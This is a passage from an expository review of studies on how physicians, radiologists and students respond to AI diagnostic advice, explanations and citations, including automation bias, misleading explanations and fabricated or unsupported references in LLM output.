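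In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so specialists' trust in machines is probably not the whole explanation. Specialists are often unsure of an answer, and people who are unsure rely on advice.

### Physicians trained to evaluate AI

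A course on how language models fail might add some protection for physicians, because medical practice does not teach this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

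The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

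Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The reasoning score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
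| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The effect of a single wrong recommendation may well be larger than these differences, because only half of the second group's cases contained an error. If the scores average over all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the diagnosis. Any physicians who never opened the recommendations would have reduced the measured differences further.

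However, the first group had the benefit of good advice. A physician who spotted every planted error and worked out those cases alone would still have lacked that help. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so its results cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the effect of lacking good advice.

The trial also cannot show whether the training worked. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, and that untrained physicians might have done much worse or the same. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to eliminate the problem.

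A follow-up trial suggests that trained physicians still lacked information about which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 physicians with AI training who worked on six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings gave them information about individual recommendations, in addition to the course's general lesson that models make mistakes. The researchers tested the benchmark accuracy and the ratings together, so the benefit could have come from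 either.

The little evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared the clinical notes of physicians whose consultations involved the chatbot with those of physicians who worked without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong, which is what the vignette trials tested.

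### Self-rated expertise, confidence and effort

The evidence that expertise gives no protection comes from quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher answered more questions correctly and were more confident, but the model persuaded them about as often as it persuaded other participants. In probability, the self-described experts were slightly easier to persuade. By contrast, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys thinking hard, were about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded.

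This is weak evidence about specialists, because most of the participants were undergraduates and only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". The questions were also so tricky that the undergraduates averaged about 49%, which is what guessing would produce on two-option questions. Taking a physics course seldom teaches a student enough to solve a puzzle that most people get wrong. The result on effort may apply better to specialists, since expertise doesn't help a specialist who accepts a fluent answer without working through it.

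Across the four experiments, confidence protected people mainly when they were right. Jones and colleagues estimated that the model would persuade 82% of people who held a correct answer with 50% confidence, and 60% of those who held it with 90% confidence. For people who held a wrong answer, the same increase in confidence reduced the rate only from 83% to 77%. People whose confidence rests on knowledge can use that knowledge to counter a false argument. But confidence alone is a poor sign of knowledge, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

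The third experiment was the hardest test of firm opinions. For the last conversation, the researchers picked the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and had the model argue for the wrong answer. The always-wrong model persuaded 48% of people who had received no feedback. Other participants got only a one-line message stating the wrong answer. When the source of that message had always been wrong and participants had not been told, it persuaded 16%. Firm, correct opinions therefore held up fairly well against a bare assertion but much less well against an argument.

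Participants noticed some of the errors. In the earlier conversations without feedback, they accepted the model's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who rejected its false claims trusted it no less at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. Feedback did not fully solve this. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the model fail four times in a row still followed it on 61% of the final questions, which they had been unsure about. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 in the survey afterwards.

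A specialist who corrects a model's false claim about her own subject could easily make the mistake of still trusting the model about a neighbouring subject, where she could not have caught a false claim.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as expertise. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience on a task they do for a living, and found that experience made a clear difference. Jones and colleagues compared students who thought they knew some physics with students who thought they knew less, and found no difference. The participants in the dermatology study fall between these groups, because they were physicians but their unaided accuracy of 11.5% means that few were experts at naming these conditions from a photograph. How well a person does the same task without help is therefore a better guide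 to protection than their job title.

The material that experts are judging also matters. A physician who reads a model's argument may see only the evidence it includes, whereas a radiologist can see the whole image. The experienced radiologists still gave way to AI suggestions that came with no argument. Having the evidence in view does not help much if it is ambiguous, because a suggestion can influence the second look at a doubtful shadow just as it influenced the first.

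It helps to check a claim in a way that does not depend on the AI's advice. One quiz question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to argue for day five, it switched to the right answer in 54% of conversations, since one line of arithmetic refutes the claim. Most questions had no such easy refutation, and the model seldom switched. The newer GPT-5 never switched in 702 conversations, although the researchers had removed the sourdough question by then. Experts should not count on a model to abandon a false position.

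Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI helped physicians more in some medical trials than in others. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy, software that highlights possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom physicians found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The physician can inspect a highlighted spot in a moment. Goh and colleagues, by contrast, gave physicians written cases that required open-ended reasoning. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Checking a complete diagnosis takes longer, because the physician has to do much of the reasoning needed to produce it. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that experts are simply credulous or stubborn.

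The trial by Goh and colleagues also shows the downside of resistance, since the physicians would have scored well above 76% if they had adopted GPT-4's good answers more often. Nobody measured why they didn't. They may have prompted the model badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are the most likely to override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgment. Experts who ignore the model avoid its errors, but their patients also lose the benefit of its correct answers.

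The remaining difference is feedback, which can help or mislead the expert. The first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct, so the only track record they had made the system look more reliable than it was. In the quiz experiments, trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when participants learned that the model had been wrong. A specialist who never learns how her cases turned out will probably keep trusting the model as much as she did at first, however many years she has practised.

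Experts may also lose some of their protection by using AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI for detecting growths. In colonoscopies they performed without the AI, the endoscopists' detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. A different mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and nobody has shown that it lasts or that language models have a similar effect. But if the effect is real, the specialists who consult an AI most often will gradually become worse at noticing its mistakes.

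## Explanations attached to wrong answers

An AI's explanation gives a specialist more to check, but it helps her catch mistakes only if the reasons for a wrong answer look worse than the reasons for a right one. Language models can write a coherent case for both right and wrong answers.

### How coherent reasons support a wrong answer

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its experiment. A 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack needs a drug for his blood lipids. His LDL cholesterol is above target, and his triglycerides are more than three times the recommended limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30%, with the explanation that statins come first for a patient at such high risk. It could have generated an explanation favoring fenofibrate from the same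 test results, since fenofibrate works particularly well against very high triglycerides, and every fact in either explanation would be true.

The model produces an answer and writes reasons that fit it. If the answer is wrong, the reasons are usually just as fluent and detailed, because the model has no signal of the error. Coherent reasons make the reader more confident in the answer, so she is more likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong.

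This habit makes sense with human advisers. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues), another version of the same paper, cites research in which people gave richer explanations for right answers than for wrong ones. The model's explanations did not differ significantly in this way.

If an explanation would be just as convincing when the recommendation was wrong, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't make the reader more confident in the recommendation unless she checks something in it.

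### Medical students with and without explanations

Khanna and colleagues tested this on 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school, whom the paper often calls physicians. In each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw GPT-4o's recommendation and then divided the points again. This gave 3,855 decisions in total. Half of the students also saw the model's explanation. Students earned more money for putting more points on the right drug. Accuracy here means the average probability they gave to the right drug after the advice.

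| | AI right (73% of cases) | AI wrong (27% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The explanations helped overall because the model was usually right:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

The benefit vanishes when the AI's error rate *e* reaches about 56%, where 6.3 × (1 − *e*) = 4.9 × *e*. This assumes that the two effects stay the same as the AI gets worse, which is unlikely if users notice its mistakes. The estimates are also uncertain. The other version of the paper reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points, which would put the break-even error rate at 48% and the net gain at about 1.9 points, although Khanna and colleagues give a net gain of 3.2 in that version.

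The researchers also inferred how accurate each student believed the model to be from how far she moved toward its recommendation. When the model was right, students who saw explanations behaved as if it were 88.2% accurate, which is 15.2 points too high. Students who saw no explanation behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, so most of the overestimate came from the recommendation alone. When the model was wrong, the figures were 79.2% with explanations and 75.8% without.

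An example shows what such an overestimate does to a decision. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance of being right, and a model that is right 73% of the time then recommends it. If the model's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, her new probability should be:

(0.30 × 0.73) ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.82

If she treats the model as 83.9% accurate she ends at 90%, and if she treats it as 88.2% accurate she ends at 93%.

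Showing students the model's uncertainty protected them only partly. Some students saw the model's top two choices with probabilities instead of a single recommendation. When the top choice was wrong, these students chose the right drug 18.2% of the time without an explanation and 11.6% with one. Students who saw a single wrong recommendation chose the right drug 10.4% of the time without an explanation and 7.3% with one. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, because explanations lowered accuracy more among students who saw probabilities. But those students still did better on these cases than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation.

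### Which students lose from explanations

Explanations for wrong answers mainly harmed students who began with the right answer. When the model recommended a wrong drug, these students still chose the right one 35.7% of the time without an explanation and 21.3% of the time with one. When the model agreed with them, an explanation raised their accuracy by only 0.6 points. Wrong explanations could do little harm to students who began with a wrong answer, and correct explanations raised their accuracy by about 14 points.

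Khanna and colleagues also split the students by ability (whether their first answers tended to be right) and by confidence. The break-even error rates in the table follow from the effects they report.

| Students | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, confident | +14.9 points | −3.7 points | 80% |
| Less able, unsure | +4.8 points | −3.0 points | 62% |
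| More able, confident | +5.0 points | −5.9 points | 46% |
| More able, unsure | +3.6 points | −12.4 points | 23% |

The model's error rate of 27% was above the break-even rate for able but unsure students, so they did slightly worse overall with explanations. This analysis was exploratory, and several of the effects could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it is worrying for specialists, who often know a good deal and are still unsure. But "able" here only means above the median for a group of students.

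Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations only to less able users, and estimate that this would increase the benefit from 3.3 points to 4.7. This comparison seems mistaken, because the 4.7 points are the average gain among users who get explanations, and half of the users would get none. Averaged over all users, the gain would be about 2.4 points, which is less than the 3.3 points from giving everyone explanations.

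### Novice students and misleading explanations

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw correct AI explanations, another saw explanations the researchers had deliberately made misleading, and a third saw none. The misleading explanations often drew false conclusions from accurate premises.

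Solan (2026), in *Study*, gives the results:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The students without explanations seem to have been guessing. Someone guessing among five options is right 20% of the time, and a quarter of their errors fall on each wrong option. The trial therefore shows how misleading explanations affect people who have almost no knowledge with which to judge them. Some explanations were much more effective than others. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students who saw explanations chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of the control group. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

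Students scored only 23% with correct explanations, which is puzzling because they followed the misleading ones on roughly 64% of all questions. If they had trusted the correct explanations as much, they would have scored about 64%. Copying an answer requires no knowledge, so the gap is not explained by the evidence, cited in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), that learners gain only shallow knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. The correct explanations may have pointed less directly to one option. Solan notes that the figures come from an unedited early version of the paper, which may contain errors. The trial is good evidence that plausible false explanations mislead novices, but weak evidence that false explanations are more persuasive than true ones.

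### Radiologists, reasoning and lists

Explanations look more useful in an experiment on practising specialists. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

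| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation was itself factually right or wrong.)

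The lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189, so length does not explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gave radiologists something to test against their own knowledge, and that a list of five options made them less likely to think of a sixth. Older research similarly found that people tend not to notice when a diagram of a machine's possible faults leaves some out.

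However, radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or only a single diagnosis. Some of the reasoning's advantage over the other formats may also come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but the reasoning had no significant benefit in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists who saw the reasoning got 94.0% of those cases right, compared with 95.8% for those who saw the list and 89.6% for those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the choice of format could matter most.

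The figures for wrong advice also come from few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases in the reasoning format and on seven in the list format, so the list may have contained more tempting errors. The radiologists gave only one answer per case, so "followed" includes anyone who would have made the same mistake without GPT-4's advice. The experiment gives some reason to prefer reasoning to a list, but the size of the difference is uncertain. It also suggests that experienced radiologists, unlike the medical students in Wuhan, can read a detailed rationale without becoming much more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

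### Reasoning that came too late to help

In a study of rare blood diseases, showing physicians a model's reasoning after its answer did not help them when the answer was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, seven at each of four levels of experience, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists. Each diagnosed five real cases three times: alone, after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and after seeing its reasoning.

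The list improved the less experienced doctors' diagnoses so much that their scores no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. The haematologists, who had started with high scores, did not improve significantly. Adding the reasoning produced no further significant gain in any group.

Yu and colleagues called the model's output "biased" when its ten diagnoses did not include the right one. Physicians who saw a biased list were much more likely to stay at the same score or get worse, with an odds ratio of 45.9. After they had also read the reasoning, the odds ratio was 54.2. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from about 6 or 7 to several thousand. They also count physicians who gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the list together with those who were wrong from the start and did not improve. The study therefore shows that reading the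 reasoning did not make up for a biased list, but it cannot show how often the list made physicians' diagnoses worse.

Unsurprisingly, the reasoning did not help. When a model misses a disease, its explanation usually covers why the diseases it did list are plausible, so a physician cannot learn from it which disease is missing. The physicians rated the biased output as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so their ratings don't show that they noticed the problem in time.

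### More persuasive explanations, similar accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that making an AI's explanations more persuasive had little effect on the accuracy of people's predictions. The 320 online participants, who were not experts, predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction that was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some participants saw only that prediction, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

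Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. But participants followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated language, did not increase reliance further and slowed people down.

An explanation can make people follow an AI more often without changing their overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on two-choice questions, and an explanation makes people follow its right answers 3 percentage points more often and its wrong answers 7 points more often. Accuracy rises by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and falls by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, so it does not change. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Marusich and colleagues observed.

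The experiment is better evidence about style than about explanations in general. It suggests that forceful wording adds little once an explanation is coherent. Participants also learned after every decision whether they were right, which physicians seldom do.

### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation of a wrong answer misleads people depends largely on whether it has visible flaws. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The participants were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Three experienced radiologists had rated each explanation's factual accuracy, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. When the finding was wrong, obvious errors in the explanation exposed the mistake, but a mostly accurate explanation misled participants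 into agreeing. Poor explanations also led participants to reject correct findings.

An explanation therefore helps readers judge an answer when correct answers come with better explanations and readers can tell the difference. This helps explain why students and specialists respond differently. Spitzer's radiologists could check each step of the reasoning against the scan, and in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians were not swayed by explanations that misled laypeople. A student who does not know when triglycerides matter more than cholesterol can only judge whether the argument sounds right. Even so, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

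People can also mistake other features of an AI's output for evidence. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 online participants to judge used-car prices with AI advice. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical specifications. When these conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement did not make people more careful. Citations had a similar two-sided effect on the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues.

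Better models may not solve the problem. If the error rate fell to 5% and the effects that Khanna and colleagues measured stayed the same, explanations would raise accuracy by about 5.7 points on average. But as models write better explanations, the flaws that helped Kayser's participants spot wrong findings may become rarer, and specialists would then be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

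## Citations and the appearance of evidence

A citation should make a wrong answer easier to catch than an explanation does, because it points to a document that the model didn't write. If a model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, a specialist can open the guideline and see whether it recommends that drug. But she may read only a highlighted passage, or just notice that there is a source, and a model can provide both a passage and a source for a wrong answer.

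### How a model attaches sources to an answer

Most systems that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and gives it to the model along with the question. CORA, a dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues built, is one example. One model plans a search of guidelines and a textbook, and the software retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query. If the model judges that these are not enough to answer the question, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. A ranking program then selects and numbers the ten best passages, and a second model writes an answer from them and lists the numbers of the passages it used. This procedure does not guarantee that the listed passages support the answer.

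Citations can mislead in three ways. The source may not exist, which is most likely when a model writes references from memory. It may exist but not support the claim, such as when a trial tested the same drug in a different group of patients. Or it may support the claim, but the answer leaves out other studies that found the opposite. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that displaying a citation often establishes only whether the source exists, and sometimes doesn't establish even that.

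### Physicians with a citing assistant

Chanda and colleagues tested CORA on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Three were residents, and 20 had practised for at least ten years after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly with CORA as their only aid. CORA's answers came from Meta's Llama-4 Scout.

For each question, the physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted and the names of the guidelines and textbook hidden. She rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, whether or not she thought the answer was correct. She then kept or changed her own answer, and she never learned which answers were right.

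Across the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. All together, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Seventeen of those 23 reversals were on questions that CORA got wrong. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's original right answer, so some changes must have been second thoughts or slips.

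The physicians' use of advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

It was reasonable to take CORA's citations seriously. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. These figures imply that apparent support was about 1.9 times as likely when CORA was right as when it was wrong, and that a lack of support was about 3.6 times as likely when CORA was wrong as when it was right. A lack of support was therefore stronger evidence of an error than apparent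 support was of a correct answer.

The physicians also kept their own wrong answers when CORA was right (61 times) more often than they gave up right answers for CORA's wrong ones (17 times). CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have scored higher by always deferring to it.

### When help and harm cancel

That comparison depends on how often the model is right when the physician is wrong, and the reverse. Call the number of cases where only the model is right *A* and the number where only the physician is right *B*. The physician gains *A* × adoption and loses *B* × (1 − resistance), using the two rates defined earlier. Help and harm cancel when:

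*B* ÷ *A* = adoption ÷ (1 − resistance)

At the rates for all cases, the assistant does more harm than good only if cases where the physician is right and the AI is wrong outnumber the reverse by more than about 1.8 to 1 (0.643 ÷ 0.354). The threshold is about 1.2 to 1 (0.769 ÷ 0.652) with apparently supportive citations and about 4.3 to 1 without them.

The actual ratio in the study was 48 to 171, or about 0.3 to 1, so CORA was well within the safe range. A more accurate physician benefits less from a model's advice and is at greater risk of being misled by it. Suppose that the physician's and the model's errors are independent and that she uses advice as these physicians did. If she is right 71% of the time alone, a model whose citations appear to support its advice does net harm only when its accuracy is below about 67%. If she is right 90% of the time, the threshold is about 88%, slightly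 above CORA's accuracy. A specialist that accurate would probably resist bad advice more often than these physicians did. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is far worse than prescribing an unnecessary cream.

### Whether the citations caused the deference

The most worrying figure, 34.8%, is based on 23 decisions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, and that uncertainty alone means the 1.2-to-1 threshold could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.6.

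The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure of her own answer may have read the passages generously, and might have switched even without them. A wrong option that is nearly right is also tempting in itself, and textbook passages are more likely to seem to support it. In both cases, apparent support would correlate with switching without causing it. Some of the "wrong" advice may also have been right, if guidelines had changed since the examiners wrote the questions.

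The procedure could also have made the effect smaller or larger than it would be in a clinic. Physicians had to assess every passage before deciding, which is more checking than a busy reader does, but they could not see whether a passage came from a respected guideline.

Randomised evidence that citations raise trust comes from the general public. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 online participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rate its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though relevant ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and hovering over the citation number to see the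 web address counted as checking.

Experiments on clinicians have also found large effects on trust. OpenTrain summarises a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians saw AI treatment recommendations, some broken down into single claims with links to guidelines. This format raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Higher trust is an improvement only if it rises more for correct recommendations than for wrong ones. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists preferred a chatbot that showed its source text to ordinary ChatGPT, but that chatbot's recommendations were also correct more often (73%, compared with 50%).

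To find out whether citations themselves weaken resistance to wrong answers, researchers would have to vary the citations while keeping the answer the same. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, a passage that is only on the same topic, a passage that contradicts the answer, or no citation. The key comparison would be between wrong answers with an on-topic passage and the same wrong answers without a citation.

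Such a trial need not be much larger than the original. If 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, received wrong advice on half of them, and were right 71% of the time without AI, there would be about 260 cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Dividing these equally between no citation, an on-topic passage and a contradictory passage would give about 87 cases each. The trial would then have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 80% to 60%, or somewhat less because each physician contributes several decisions.

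### Real sources that do not support the claim

Current models often cite real pages that do not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions and compared their claims with the pages they cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported the claim. Another model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true rates of support may be somewhat higher.

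More searching made the problem worse. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the cited pages remained on topic. A long report with many working links can therefore look better researched than a short one but be less reliable.

Asking for exact quotations helps only partly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, told 14 models to answer clinical questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached one to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5-mini, had full support for 78.3% of its claims.

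Almost all of the gap for Opus 5 came from partial support, where a quotation might confirm the drug but not the dose. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims were therefore well founded, but a reader couldn't tell that from the original quotations. A physician who gets used to accepting partial quotations may also accept them for claims that the guideline does not support.

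Models can also mislead scientists who ask whether anyone has already studied their question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems assessed papers that the researchers supplied. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match for the question. A scientist who believed such a claim might drop an original project.

Human authors also misrepresent sources. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a 2015 review of the medical literature that found errors in 25.4% of quotations, including major errors in 11.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for models because the definitions of an error differ, but they show that specialists were relying on unchecked citations long before they used chatbots.

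### Sources that do not exist

Invented sources are easier to detect than real sources that don't support the claim, but models still often produce them. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports a test in which six models supplied references for 63,944 passages from papers. Of GPT-5.1's references, 70.5% matched a publication in a large database. An audit of 100 of its unmatched references found that 79 were invented or gave a real work an inaccurate title, which implies that about 23% of all its references had one of these faults.

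Web search reduces fabricated citations but doesn't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems with web access and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. Giving three models a tool to check their own links reduced the share of dead links to below 1%. But a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and readers will have fewer dead links to make them suspicious.

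Some invented references reach the scientific literature. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) describes an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that the audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

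A second audit produced a much higher estimate. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a library of journal articles. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered these collections in 2025. They put the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% of references in August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 that HealthDay reports from the first audit for late 2025.

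Most of the difference probably comes from method. The first audit counted individual references that it could not find in any of several databases after filtering out other explanations, a strict approach that misses some invented references. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen since before LLMs came into wide use and attributed the whole increase to invention, although some of those titles may merely be hard to trace. When invented references are rare, even small errors can distort the estimate. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were invented, then corrected the figure to about 0.14% after finding faults in its own method. The increase is therefore much better established than the exact rate.

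Expert review does not reliably remove these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. This is good evidence that reviewers rarely check reference lists, but weak evidence that the invented references persuaded them, because one false entry in a list of 50 may not have affected their opinion of the paper.

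### Real sources from a mixed literature

A reader who checks that a source exists and supports the claim still can't see what the model left out. Chat systems leave out most of what they find. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in real conversations ChatGPT cited 13.3% of its search results, Grok 1.8% and DeepSeek 34.1%. A low rate leaves the model a lot of room to choose which sources the reader sees, though it isn't evidence of bias, since many results are irrelevant or repetitive.

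Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that models favour prominent scientists when they suggest references. Invented references that named real scientists tended to name people with more publications and citations than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers, though the audit could not establish directly whether models had suggested many of them. If they had, a specialist who relies on a model's reading list may see less work by lesser-known researchers, including work that disagrees with the prevailing view.

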